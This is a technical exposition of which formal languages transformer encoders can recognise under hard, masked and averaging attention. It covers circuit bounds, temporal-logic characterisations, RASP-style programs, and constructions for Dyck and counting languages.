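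For DYCK-1, Hahn first fixes the opening fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets. Fixing which position each head attends to then requires setting at most another tenth of the string. The remaining free brackets can still be chosen to balance the string, because the opening brackets at the front keep the running count of unclosed brackets from falling below zero. Reversing one free bracket that doesn't affect the encoder's output then unbalances the string, but the encoder still accepts it.

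The proof gives little information about strings of practical length. One round turns a bound of $c$ bits into $c(2^c kH + 1)$, so even with $k = 200$ and two heads, the bound is 801 after one layer and more than $2^{801}$ after two. The true threshold may be far lower, as the one-layer case suggests. Amiri and colleagues strengthened the theorem by showing that, for a given share of free symbols, their bound depends only on the numbers of layers and heads and the size of the alphabet. The limitation therefore remains even if the width and all the weights change with the length of the input.

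### Why a few bits per position are enough

Hao and colleagues turn every leftmost-hard encoder into a family of AC0 circuits. In their definition of an encoder, the vectors may be any mathematical objects, and the functions that compute scores and new vectors may be arbitrary, even functions that no program can compute.

The first step is to rewrite the encoder in a normal form that replaces each vector with a record of what went into it. In the input layer, the record at position $i$ is the triple (symbol, $i$, $n$). In every later layer, it consists of the position's previous record and the $H$ records that its heads selected. The original vector can be recomputed from this record. The normal form also replaces each attention score with its rank in the sorted list of all scores possible at that input length. Leftmost-hard attention uses only the order of the scores, so every head selects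 the same position as before.

These records are short. After $k$ layers a record takes

$$(H+1)^k \,\big(2\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil + s\big)$$

bits, where $s$ is the number of bits needed for one symbol. With two heads, and two bits per symbol to leave room for an end marker, a string of a thousand bits needs 22 bits per position at the input and 198 after two layers. A string of a million bits needs 378 after two layers.

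A circuit can store any function of $c \log_2 n$ bits as a table, using one AND gate for each possible input and an OR gate over the inputs for which the answer is 1. The table has $n^c$ rows, which is polynomial in $n$, and the circuit has depth 3. The circuit can therefore look up the values of any scoring function of this many bits, however complicated the function is.

For each head and position, the circuit looks up all $n$ scores and compares every pair. It marks the leftmost position with the highest score and copies that position's record. In Hao and colleagues' construction, this takes 11 levels of gates per layer, plus 3 to decide whether to accept the input. Since the number of layers is constant, so is the circuit's depth. The proof does not extend to average-hard attention, because averages over arbitrary sets of positions can take exponentially many values.

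The theorem rules out MAJORITY as well as PARITY, and it gives a shorter proof for DYCK-1. If we put $n$ opening brackets before any string of $n$ brackets and $n$ closing brackets after it, the result is balanced exactly when the original string has as many opening as closing brackets. AC0 circuits that recognised DYCK-1 could therefore also test whether two symbols occur equally often, which Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved impossible. Kolaitis and Sengupta state the bound for numbers of any rational precision, so extra precision doesn't help.

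### What one position at a time can achieve

Leftmost-hard encoders are good at matching positions. Hao and colleagues describe a two-layer encoder that recognises palindromes, which form a context-free language that isn't regular. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror image and records whether the two symbols differ. In the second, the last position attends to the leftmost mismatch, and the encoder rejects if there is one. It rejects abcca, for example, because position 2 holds b and position 4 holds c.

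Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) proved a much more general lower bound in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*. They showed that these encoders recognise every language definable in FO[Mon], first-order logic with arbitrary predicates on single positions. The predicates may depend on the string length $n$, so one of them can mark the middle of the string and help to define $a^m b^m$. Another can mark the prime-numbered positions and help to define the set of strings of a's of prime length.

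A first-order formula can refer to several positions at once, but an encoder stores one vector per position. Barceló and colleagues therefore use linear temporal logic, whose subformulas each need only one value per position, and build the encoder one subformula at a time. The position encoding supplies the predicates, and feed-forward layers compute "and", "or" and "not".

The operator **until** needs attention. "$\varphi$ **until** $\psi$" holds at position $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some $j \ge i$ and $\varphi$ holds from $i$ up to just before $j$. To check this, a head has to find the first position from $i$ onwards where $\varphi$ fails or $\psi$ holds, and test $\psi$ there. Let $t_j$ be 0 at such stopping positions and 1 elsewhere, and set it to 0 at the last position so that the head always finds one. The score is

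$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(2^{-i} - 2^{-j})}{10}\right) - 10\,t_j$$

The second term rules out every position that isn't a stopping position. The cosine is larger when $2^{-i}$ and $2^{-j}$ are closer. For $i = 3$, the difference between them is 0 at position 3, 0.063 at position 4, 0.094 at position 5 and less than 0.125 at all later positions, compared with 0.125 at position 2 and 0.375 at position 1. The head therefore gives the highest score to the nearest stopping position to the right, even though no mask prevents it from attending to positions on the left.

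The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it would be impractical on real hardware. The scores differ by amounts that shrink like $4^{-i}$, so they become indistinguishable in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic after about ten positions.

FO with the remainder predicates MOD already defines every regular language in AC0. Together with the upper bound of Hao and colleagues, this implies that a leftmost-hard encoder recognises a regular language exactly when the language is in AC0. It can recognise (aa)\*, because the position encoding supplies the parity of the length, but it cannot recognise PARITY, because that parity depends on the symbols.

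These encoders recognise some languages that FO[Mon] cannot define, such as the palindromes over two letters. On strings of one fixed length, an FO[Mon] formula acts like a finite automaton that reads each symbol together with the predicate values at its position, and the number of states doesn't grow with the length. To check palindromes of length $n$, the automaton would need a different state for each of the $2^{n/2}$ possible first halves. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barceló, 2025) shows that an encoder can use its position encoding to order the positions as 1, $n$, 2, $n-1$ and so on. In that order abccba becomes aabbcc, and a simple formula can check that the symbol at each odd position matches the next one.

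### An AC0 language that escapes

Barceló and colleagues proved that no leftmost-hard encoder can recognise an AC0 language called approximate majority. Ajtai showed in 1983 that a family of AC0 circuits can accept every bit string in which at least two thirds of the bits are 1s and reject every string in which at most one third are, with either answer allowed in between. Approximate majority is the set of strings that one such family accepts.

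One way to build these circuits is to sample bits at random. An AND gate over $2\log_2 n$ randomly chosen bits outputs 1 with probability of at least about $n^{-1.2}$ if two thirds of the bits are 1s, and at most about $n^{-3.2}$ if one third are. The circuit takes the OR of $n^{2.5}$ such gates, and then the AND of $n$ such ORs. For large $n$, the chance of error on any particular string is below $2^{-n}$. There are only $2^n$ strings, so some choice of samples makes no errors on any of them.

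If an encoder recognised the language, then by Hahn's theorem fixing a tenth of the bits would make its output depend on at most $c$ others. Once those are fixed too, the remaining bits cannot change the output. But the circuit rejects the string if they are all 0, because it then has at most $n/10 + c$ ones, and accepts it if they are all 1, because it then has at least $9n/10 - c$ ones. The encoder must therefore be wrong on one of the two strings. The sampling circuit uses about $n^{3.5}$ small AND gates, whereas an encoder layer has only $nH$ heads, and Hahn's proof relies on the number of heads growing no faster than $n$.

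The escape doesn't depend on strange, uncomputable circuits. Barceló and colleagues cite a result by Viola that a program can produce suitable circuits in polynomial time. Leftmost-hard encoders therefore recognise a class strictly between FO[Mon] and AC0:

| Language | Definable in FO[Mon] | Recognised by a leftmost-hard encoder | In AC0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (aa)\*, $a^m b^m$ | yes | yes | yes |
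| palindromes | no | yes | yes |
| approximate majority | no | no | yes |
| PARITY, MAJORITY, DYCK-1 | no | no | no |

### How close trained heads come

Softmax gives every position some weight, so a head cannot be locked completely. With softmax, head 1 in the eight-bit example gives position 3 a weight of 0.988 on the input 00100000. Flipping the first bit raises the score at position 1 from 2 to 4, and the weight on position 3 falls to 0.982. The free bit now has a small effect on the head's output, which later layers could amplify. The proof of the impossibility theorem therefore fails for softmax encoders, and its conclusion is false for them too, since Chiang and Cholak built one by hand that recognises PARITY.

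Some trained heads come very close to the idealisation. A common measure is the entropy of a head's weights, which is 0 if one position gets all the weight and $\ln m$ if $m$ positions share it equally. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) reports heads whose entropy stays below a tiny value such as 0.00001 for every query, and others whose entropy varies from query to query. But low entropy can mislead, because much of the apparent focus is on the start of the text, where many heads put weight regardless of the query. *Contribution Weights* (2026) measured an average entropy of 1.21 for LLaMA-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, but 2.61 after excluding the first token. If the logarithms are natural, these figures correspond to an even spread over about 3 and 14 positions.

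Training seems to push attention towards fewer positions. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) tracked the median "kept fraction", which falls as attention concentrates, and found that it dropped from 0.67 to 0.30 while a model learned to predict the next token in real books. The fraction also changed on shuffled text, where the model learned almost nothing, so concentration alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful. The paper also sorts attention heads into three types, one of which spreads its weight broadly. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences had more concentrated attention at every length tested.

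Softmax approximates hard attention less closely on longer strings unless the gaps between scores grow. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. In the paper's experiment, the attention of a model trained on sets of at most 16 items became closer to uniform on larger sets.

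Amiri and colleagues defend the model because language models rely heavily on focused heads and because it allows strong proofs of impossibility. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that leftmost-hard and softmax attention are equally powerful in the special case of masked transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding.

Without those conditions, even the lower bounds don't transfer automatically. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) shows that softmax attention can simulate any hard-attention transformer if its scores are scaled up by an amount that depends on the smallest gap between the highest score and the rest. That gap can shrink as strings get longer, as it does in the construction for **until**, so the scaling has to grow with length. Lin and Barceló list as an open question whether softmax encoders recognise every language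 that leftmost-hard encoders do.

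## Masked hard attention and the star-free languages

For unmasked encoders with leftmost-hard attention, there is a gap between the lower bound FO[Mon] and the upper bound AC0. The exact class is known for a slightly different network, in which each position attends only to earlier positions, ties go to the rightmost position, and there is no position encoding. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that such encoders recognise exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with order, which are the star-free languages. These encoders can recognise a\*b\* and (ab)\*, but not (aa)\*, PARITY or any language that isn't regular.

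The proof doesn't translate formulas directly into weight matrices. It goes through a small programming language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) to describe what an encoder computes without writing out its weights. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per position. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as feed-forward layers do. Information moves between positions only through two operations that imitate attention. The first, `select`, compares every pair of positions and records which pairs meet a condition. The second, `aggregate`, gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. For example, if position 3 selects positions 1 to 3 and their values are 10, 20 and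 30, it receives 20.

To reverse a string, each position selects the one at the same distance from the other end and copies its symbol. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the positions that each position selected. If each position selects every position with the same symbol, `selector_width` turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

A RASP program shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. The program for SHUFFLE-DYCK-2 has 23 lines and compiles to two layers with three heads in total, the same as the network that Bhattamishra and colleagues built by hand. Weiss and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to report, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur as often as it does. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, though they had also trained its attention weights to match those of their program.

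RASP puts no real limit on its elementwise operations, and its numbers can grow with the length of the string. It is therefore too powerful to describe exactly which languages a realistic encoder can recognise.

### B-RASP

B-RASP, the Boolean version, allows only the values 0 and 1. A program starts with one Boolean vector for each symbol, so $Q_a(i)$ is 1 if position $i$ holds an a. Each line then computes a new vector. A position-wise line combines earlier vectors with "and", "or" and "not". An attention line has the form

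$$P(i) := \blacktriangleright_j [\,j < i,\ S(j)\,]\ \ V(j) : D(i)$$

To compute $P(i)$, the program finds the rightmost position $j$ before $i$ where $S$ is 1, and returns the value of $V$ there. If $S$ is 0 at every earlier position, it returns the default $D(i)$. Replacing ► with ◄ selects the leftmost such position, and the mask $j > i$ restricts the search to positions after $i$. The program accepts if its output vector $Y$ is 1 at the last position.

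### A program compiled line by line

Consider the strings over {a, b, c} in which every b has an a somewhere before it. Four lines recognise them:

$$\begin{aligned}
A(i) &:= \blacktriangleright_j [\,j < i,\ Q_a(j)\,]\ \ 1 : 0 \\
E(i) &:= Q_b(i) \wedge \neg A(i) \\
F(i) &:= \blacktriangleright_j [\,j < i,\ E(j)\,]\ \ 1 : 0 \\
Y(i) &:= \neg E(i) \wedge \neg F(i)
\end{aligned}$$

$A$ marks the positions that have an a before them, $E$ marks each b that breaks the rule, and $F$ marks the positions that come after such a b. On cbab the program computes:

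| | c | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $Q_b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $E$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $F$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last entry of $Y$ is 0, so the program rejects the string. On cabb, $E$ and $F$ are 0 everywhere and the program accepts.

An encoder with two layers and one head per layer can run this program. Each position's vector has one number for each of the six rows of the table, plus a seventh that is always 1 and serves as the query.

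1. The first attention layer computes $A$. The key is $Q_a$, so an earlier a scores 1 and any other symbol scores 0. The head copies $Q_a$ from the position it selects into the place for $A$. If there is no earlier a, all earlier positions tie at 0, and the head selects one of them and copies a 0. Position 1 has nothing to attend to and also receives 0.
2. The first feed-forward layer computes $E = \mathrm{ReLU}(Q_b - A)$.
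3. The second attention layer uses $E$ as the key and copies it into the place for $F$.
4. The second feed-forward layer computes $Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - E - F)$, and the encoder accepts if $Y - \tfrac{1}{2}$ at the last position is positive.

All the scores are 0 or 1, so the same weights work at every length and need very little precision.

### From a formula to an encoder

Every star-free language has a formula in linear temporal logic. Gabbay and colleagues showed in 1980 that the operator **since** is enough, without **until**, if the formula only has to give its verdict at the last position. To compile such a formula, the encoder computes one Boolean vector for each subformula. Feed-forward layers handle "and", "or" and "not", and one attention operation handles each "$\varphi$ **since** $\psi$":

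$$P(i) := \blacktriangleright_j [\,j < i,\ \neg P_\varphi(j) \vee P_\psi(j)\,]\ \ P_\psi(j) : 0$$

The head attends to the nearest earlier position where $\varphi$ fails or $\psi$ holds. If $\psi$ holds there, $\varphi$ has held at every position in between, so the formula is true. Otherwise $\varphi$ has failed since $\psi$ last held, or $\psi$ has never held, so the formula is false. For example, when "$Q_a$ **since** $Q_b$" is evaluated on the string baaca, the head at position 4 attends to the b, past two a's, so the formula is true there. At position 5 it attends to the c, so the formula is false.

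Barceló and colleagues needed a cosine score to find this position without a mask. Here the mask and the tie-breaking rule find it.

An encoder that outputs a symbol at every position needs heads that look right as well as left. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) shows that B-RASP programs used this way compute exactly the aperiodic rational functions, the string-to-string counterpart of the star-free languages.

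### From an encoder back to a formula

The other direction depends on the fact that, without position encodings, only finitely many different vectors can ever occur. In the input layer there is one vector per symbol. A head adds one earlier vector or nothing, so a position's new vector depends only on its old one and the one it selected. For an alphabet of $s$ symbols and one head per layer, the number of possible vectors after $k$ layers is at most

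$$(s+1)^{2^k} - 1$$

With two symbols, there are at most 8 distinct vectors after one layer, 80 after two and 6,560 after three, however long the string is. Seven bits are therefore enough to identify a vector after two layers, and a B-RASP program can store each bit as a Boolean vector. In Hao and colleagues' proof for arbitrary position encodings, each record must include a position, so the number of bits grows with the length of the string.

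There are also only finitely many possible attention scores. For each score $v$, the program runs two kinds of attention operation. One checks that no earlier position scores more than $v$, and the other fetches the value at the rightmost earlier position that scores exactly $v$. Together they give the head's output when $v$ is the highest score. A feed-forward layer becomes a Boolean function of a fixed number of bits.

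Each attention line then becomes a formula:

$$\big(\neg S\ \textbf{since}\ (S \wedge V)\big)\ \vee\ \big(\neg(\text{true}\ \textbf{since}\ S) \wedge D\big)$$

The first part is true when $V$ held at the nearest earlier position where $S$ held. The second part gives the default when $S$ has not held before.

In a real attention layer, the score also depends on the vector at position $i$. The program therefore runs a separate copy of the operation for each combination of bits that position $i$ might hold, which can make the program exponentially larger. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows how to convert a hard-attention transformer into an equivalent temporal formula in exponential time.

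### What position encodings add

The argument still works with a position encoding, as long as the encoding takes finitely many values over all positions and lengths. Each bit of the encoding becomes a predicate on single positions, and encoders with this encoding recognise exactly the languages definable with order and those predicates.

Sine and cosine waves with rational frequencies repeat after a fixed number of positions, so they take finitely many values. A feed-forward layer can turn them into the remainder predicates MOD. For $m \ge 2$,

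$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(2\pi(i-r)/m) - \cos(2\pi/m)\big)}{1 - \cos(2\pi/m)}$$

is 1 if $i$ leaves remainder $r$ on division by $m$, and 0 otherwise. With these encodings, masked hard-attention encoders recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, so they gain (aa)\*. The original transformer used irrational frequencies, which never repeat exactly, so this result does not cover it.

With arbitrary position encodings that take finitely many values, the class becomes exactly FO[Mon]. Unmasked leftmost-hard encoders can recognise languages outside FO[Mon], such as palindromes, because the number of values their position encodings take can grow with string length.

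An unmasked encoder cannot recognise even a\*b\* if its position encoding takes only finitely many values. In a long string many positions must share the same encoding, and the encoder cannot determine which of them comes first.

### When a position can attend to itself

The mask in these theorems is strict, so a position can't attend to itself. Most transformers in use have non-strict masks, and with hard attention this makes them weaker. Suppose a string contains the same symbol twice in a row. Both copies start with the same vector. The second copy can attend to everything the first can, plus itself, but its own vector is the same as the first copy's, so attention returns the same value for both. The copies therefore remain identical through every layer. The extra copy doesn't change what later positions receive either.

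The encoder must therefore give the same answer for ab and aab, so it cannot recognise (ab)\*. Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed that encoders with non-strict masks recognise exactly the star-free languages that are stutter-invariant, meaning that repeating a symbol in place never changes whether a string is in the language. One example is $(a^+b^+)^*$, where $a^+$ means one or more a's.

Softmax encoders without position encodings have a similar weakness. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) trained networks to recognise strings that begin with bb. With a strict mask, average accuracy was 96.3 per cent and the best run got every test string right. With a non-strict mask, the average was 74.4 per cent and the best run reached 95.8 per cent. A special start symbol can help a softmax encoder, because the attention-weighted average then changes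 as a run of identical symbols gets longer. It doesn't help a hard-attention encoder, because the duplicate argument still applies to the symbols after the start symbol.

### The nearest match or the first match

In the program for "every b has an a before it", the head can find any earlier a, but in the construction for **since**, the head has to find the nearest stopping position. Jerad and colleagues worked out what happens if future-masked heads break ties to the left instead, still with strict masking and no position encoding.

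If all scores are equal, a rightmost head returns the symbol immediately before the current position, while a leftmost head returns the first symbol of the string. A leftmost head's choice depends only on the order in which the different vectors first appeared. It selects the same symbol after ab, abab or abba, so its output does not indicate which symbol came last. Adding layers does not fully remove this limitation. Encoders with only leftmost heads recognise exactly the languages definable in temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

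The same languages are the ones recognised by an automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it. An automaton for "every b has an a before it" stays in its starting state until it reads an a or a b, then moves permanently to "safe" if it read an a or "failed" if it read a b. An automaton for (ab)\* has to alternate between a state where the next letter must be a and one where it must be b, so encoders with leftmost choice can't recognise it.

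Rightmost heads can do everything that leftmost heads can. One layer marks every position that has an earlier match, and the next attends to the match without a mark, which must be the first. If the mask lets positions attend only to the right, leftmost choice gives all the star-free languages and rightmost choice gives fewer, because the result depends on whether ties go to the nearest match or the farthest.

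Tracking the latest value of something requires attending to the nearest match. Jerad and colleagues point to experiments by Liu and colleagues on "flip-flop" strings, in which the symbol after each "read" instruction must equal the one after the most recent "write". Transformers struggled with this task, and Jerad and colleagues suggest that softmax attention has no built-in way to prefer the latest of several tied positions. That lack might also help explain the success of ALiBi, a position encoding that favours recent symbols.

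Trained softmax networks fit the weaker class well. Li and Cotterell trained networks with strict future masking and no position encoding on strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The figures are for the best of 15 runs:

| Language | Definable with "earlier" alone | Best transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| an a with a b anywhere after it | yes | 100% |
| an a with a b immediately after it | no | 62.1% |
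| (ab)\* | no | 87.7% |

An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, reached 100 per cent on all three. The theorem for softmax assumes fixed precision, but 32-bit numbers are precise enough to spread attention over every position of a 500-symbol string. The limit in the proof therefore did not apply at the lengths tested, so the failures may have more to do with training than with whether suitable weights exist.

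### More layers, more languages

Extra width and extra heads cannot always replace extra attention layers. The proof uses a series of languages over {a, b, c} called STAIR. A string is in STAIR$_k$ if deleting all its c's leaves $k$ a's in a row. For example, accaca is in STAIR$_3$ but acaba is not.

An encoder with future-masked rightmost heads can recognise STAIR$_3$ in three layers. In the first layer, each a attends to the nearest earlier non-c symbol and gets a mark if that symbol is an a. In the second, an a gets a second mark if the nearest earlier non-c symbol is an a with the first mark. The third layer checks whether any position has the second mark. The same method recognises STAIR$_k$ in $k$ layers.

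Etessami and Wilke proved that a formula without **until** needs at least $k+1$ nested **since** operators to define STAIR$_{k+1}$. With multiple heads, the translation between formulas and encoders preserves depth, so an encoder of this kind with $k$ layers cannot recognise STAIR$_{k+1}$, however many heads it has. For encoders that may mix all the masks and both tie-breaking rules, the proof shows only that $2k+1$ layers recognise more languages than $k$ layers. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) studies a similar hierarchy for C-RASP, the counting version of the language.

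### What an exact result adds to a bound

An upper bound such as AC0 leaves open which languages inside it an encoder can recognise, as approximate majority showed. For masked hard-attention encoders without position encodings, a mechanical test answers this for every regular language. If any string moves some states of the language's smallest automaton around in a cycle, the language is not star-free and these encoders cannot recognise it. PARITY fails the test because a single 1 swaps its automaton's two states, while (ab)\* passes because no string moves its automaton's states in a cycle.

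The test also shows that these encoders recognise DYCK-k if brackets may nest only to a fixed depth. For one type of bracket and depth 2, Yang, Chiang and Angluin give a B-RASP program that ignores every adjacent pair "()" and checks that the remaining brackets alternate. This contradicted a theorem that Yao and colleagues had published in 2021, and one of them has since said that a lemma in their paper is false.

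An exact result predicts both which tasks are easy for a transformer and which are hard, while an upper bound alone predicts only which are hard. Altabaa and colleagues use the star-free result to predict that a task is easy if its language is star-free and hard otherwise. Of the seven theories they compare, it classifies the fewest tasks as easy.

Theorems that logicians proved about temporal formulas between 1980 and 2000 also apply to these encoders. They show that heads attending in one direction are enough to recognise every star-free language, that non-strict masks weaken the encoder, and that deeper encoders can recognise more languages. The star-free languages are also closed under reversal, so if an encoder whose heads attend only to the left can recognise a language, another such encoder can recognise the same strings written backwards.

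Encoders that average over tied positions fall outside the theorem, and they can recognise MAJORITY, which isn't even regular.

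## How averaging lets an encoder count

An encoder whose heads copy from one position at a time cannot recognise MAJORITY, but a single head that averages over the whole string can. Let all queries and keys be zero, so that every position gets the same score, and let the value be +1 at a 1 and −1 at a 0. The last position then receives

$$\frac{(\text{number of 1s}) - (\text{number of 0s})}{n}$$

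and the encoder accepts if this is greater than zero. On 1101 the values are +1, +1, −1 and +1, so the mean is 1/2 and the encoder accepts. On 1001 the mean is 0, a tie, and the encoder rejects. With the same weights, leftmost-hard attention would return only the first value, which is +1 for both strings, and would wrongly accept 1001.

Hahn's method of fixing a few symbols so that a head's output no longer depends on the others does not work here. However many symbols are fixed, flipping any other one still changes the mean by $2/n$.

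Because all the scores are equal, softmax gives exactly the same weights as average-hard attention. Any construction that uses only this uniform attention therefore works unchanged with softmax. However, its margin can be as small as $1/n$.

### Running balances

The network that Bhattamishra and colleagues built for SHUFFLE-DYCK-2 keeps a running balance for each type of bracket, and DYCK-1 needs only one. A final balance of zero is not enough, since `()()` and `)(()` both have two opening and two closing brackets. They also end in the same symbol, so an unmasked encoder without position encodings would confuse them. With future masking, each position receives the balance up to that point, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0 for `()()` and −1, 0, 1, 0 for `)(()`. The negative balance rules out the second string.

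C-RASP, the counting version of B-RASP, expresses this kind of computation. Its only way to move information between positions is to count how many positions up to $i$ satisfy a condition, as *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) defines it. DYCK-1 takes five lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
O(i) &:= \#[\,j \le i\,]\ Q_{(}(j) \\
C(i) &:= \#[\,j \le i\,]\ Q_{)}(j) \\
V(i) &:= O(i) < C(i) \\
E(i) &:= \#[\,j \le i\,]\ V(j) \\
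Y(i) &:= E(i) = 0 \ \wedge\ O(i) = C(i)
\end{aligned}$$

$O$ and $C$ count opening and closing brackets, $V$ marks negative balances, and $E$ counts the marks. On )(() the program computes:

| | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $C$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $V$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $E$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An encoder needs two attention layers, the first of which computes the balances. The second averages the sizes of the negative balances, counting all others as zero, so the average is zero exactly when the balance never went negative.

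For SHUFFLE-DYCK-k, the network needs vectors of $2k$ numbers but still only one head per layer, because one average updates every balance at once. The same method recognises Boolean expressions written with the operator first, such as ∧∼01, which means "(not 0) and 1". An operator with $m$ arguments counts as $m-1$, and a 0 or 1 counts as −1. A string is a valid expression exactly when its running total first reaches −1 at the last symbol. The totals for ∧∼01 are 1, 1, 0, −1, so it is valid. The totals for ∼10 are 0, −1, −2, so it is not valid, because the total reaches −1 before the last symbol.

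Networks trained on these tasks did best when the mask was their only source of information about position. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols to predict which symbols could come next. On SHUFFLE-DYCK-2 strings of 101 to 150 symbols, accuracy was 93.0 per cent with masking alone and 63.3 per cent with absolute position encodings added. On $a^m b^m c^m$, it was 100 per cent with masking alone and 5.3 per cent with the encodings. The encodings don't help with tracking a running balance, and beyond length 50 they take values that did not occur in training.

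### Depth and position in place of a stack

Recognising DYCK-k with two or more bracket types takes more than a separate balance for each type, which would accept ([)]. The textbook method puts each opening bracket on a stack, then for each closing bracket removes the top one and checks that the types agree. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed how an encoder can find each closing bracket's partner without a stack.

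If nesting never goes deeper than $D$, hard attention is enough. In each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be. If the two fit together, the layer marks them as matched and later layers skip them. In ([])(), the first layer matches [] and the final (), and the second matches the remaining pair. After $D$ layers, one more layer checks that no bracket is left unmatched.

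With averaging, the number of layers no longer depends on $D$. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets still open after it. A closing bracket's partner is then the nearest earlier opening bracket whose depth is one greater than the closing bracket's own:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | ) | ( | ) |
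| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partner | | | 2 | 1 | | 5 |

The bracket at position 6 has depth 0, so its partner has depth 1. Positions 1 and 5 both hold opening brackets at that depth, and the encoder uses the position encoding to choose the later one. On ([)] the depths are 1, 2, 1, 0. The encoder pairs the round bracket at position 3 with the square bracket at position 2 and rejects the string because their types differ. It doesn't need a stack because every position keeps its own bracket.

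Finding an equal depth takes some care, because attention scores are dot products and the first layer supplies the depth $d$ only as $d/i$. Yao and colleagues form the pair $(d/i,\ (D+2-d)/i)$ and apply layer normalisation, which rescales the pair to a fixed length and cancels the $1/i$. Each depth then corresponds to a different point on a circle. With $D = 2$, depth 1 gives (0.32, 0.95) at every position, and depth 2 gives (0.71, 0.71). The dot product of two of these vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and at most 0.975 if they differ. The matching head multiplies this product by $20D^2$, adds 2 for an opening bracket, and adds $j/n$ to favour later positions. The cancellation is exact only if the $\varepsilon$ in layer normalisation is zero.

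An encoder with three layers can recognise the depth-bounded language this way. Its vectors need about $\log k$ numbers each, compared with about $D \log k$ for a recurrent network. However, each of the encoder's numbers must have about $\log n$ bits.

Replacing $D$ with $n$ removes the limit on depth and extends the method to the whole of DYCK-k. Neighbouring depths then lie so close together on the circle that the position term has to shrink to $j/n^3$. In a string of 1,000 symbols, this term changes by $10^{-9}$ from one position to the next, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference away when adding the term to a score of about 20. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would produce this version.

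Trained networks show part of the mechanism. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020), the second layer of a trained network attended to the correct earlier bracket, and a start symbol represented the empty stack. Yao and colleagues note that the pattern becomes less regular as the brackets nest more deeply, as one would expect if the network had learned the depth code only for depths in its training data.

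### Temporal logic with counting

Barceló and colleagues proved that average-hard encoders with position encodings recognise every language definable in temporal logic extended with counting terms. The term $\overleftarrow{\#}\varphi$ is the number of positions up to the current one where $\varphi$ holds, and $\overrightarrow{\#}\varphi$ is the number from the current one onwards. A formula may compare weighted sums of these counts or apply any predicate $\Theta$ to a single count, for example "the number of 1s is prime". The predicate may depend on $n$.

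Comparing two counts is easy, because both come divided by the same $i$. Applying a predicate is harder, since it needs the count $c$ itself and attention delivers only $c/i$. The solution is to use the positions as a table. The position encoding stores at position $j$ whether $\Theta$ holds of the number $j$, and a head at position $i$ looks up entry $c$ with the score

$$\frac{2cj - j^2}{i}$$

which is highest at $j = c$. On 1101 the last position has $c = 3$ and $i = 4$, so the scores at positions 1 to 4 are 1.25, 2, 2.25 and 2. The head selects position 3 and finds that 3 is prime. A count of zero has no position to point to, and the encoder handles it separately.

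The logic covers all of FO[Mon], plus MAJORITY, DYCK-1 and PARITY. It also covers every language over two letters in which the order of the symbols doesn't matter. Membership in such a language depends only on a string's length and its number of 1s, so a table can list the accepted numbers of 1s for each length. As with other results that allow arbitrary position encodings, some of these tables are uncomputable. With more letters, the logic covers the set of all rearrangements of the strings in any given regular language. For instance, rearranging the strings of (abc)\* gives all strings with equally many a's, b's and c's, a language that is not context-free.

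It is not known exactly which languages average-hard encoders recognise. All of them lie in TC0, because threshold circuits can do the arithmetic of averaging. Lin and Barceló add that if TC0 and NC1 differ, these encoders recognise every regular language in TC0. The logic may be unable to define some languages that the encoders recognise, probably including DYCK-2. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* shows that average-hard encoders recognise DYCK-2 and conjectures that no formula of the logic defines it.

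A related weakness of C-RASP is that the condition it counts depends on position $j$ alone, so counting the brackets at the current position's depth takes a separate count for each possible depth. Altabaa and colleagues studied this limitation on a retrieval task of size $m$, in which a query determines which earlier information the network must return. A program with $2^m$ counting operations solves the task, and they proved that the number of operations must grow exponentially in $m$.

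### Multiplying counts

Comparisons of weighted sums of letter counts express linear conditions, such as "more a's than b's" or "at least twice as many a's as b's". *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that encoders can also compare products and powers of counts, for example to check whether the number of b's is at most the square of the number of a's.

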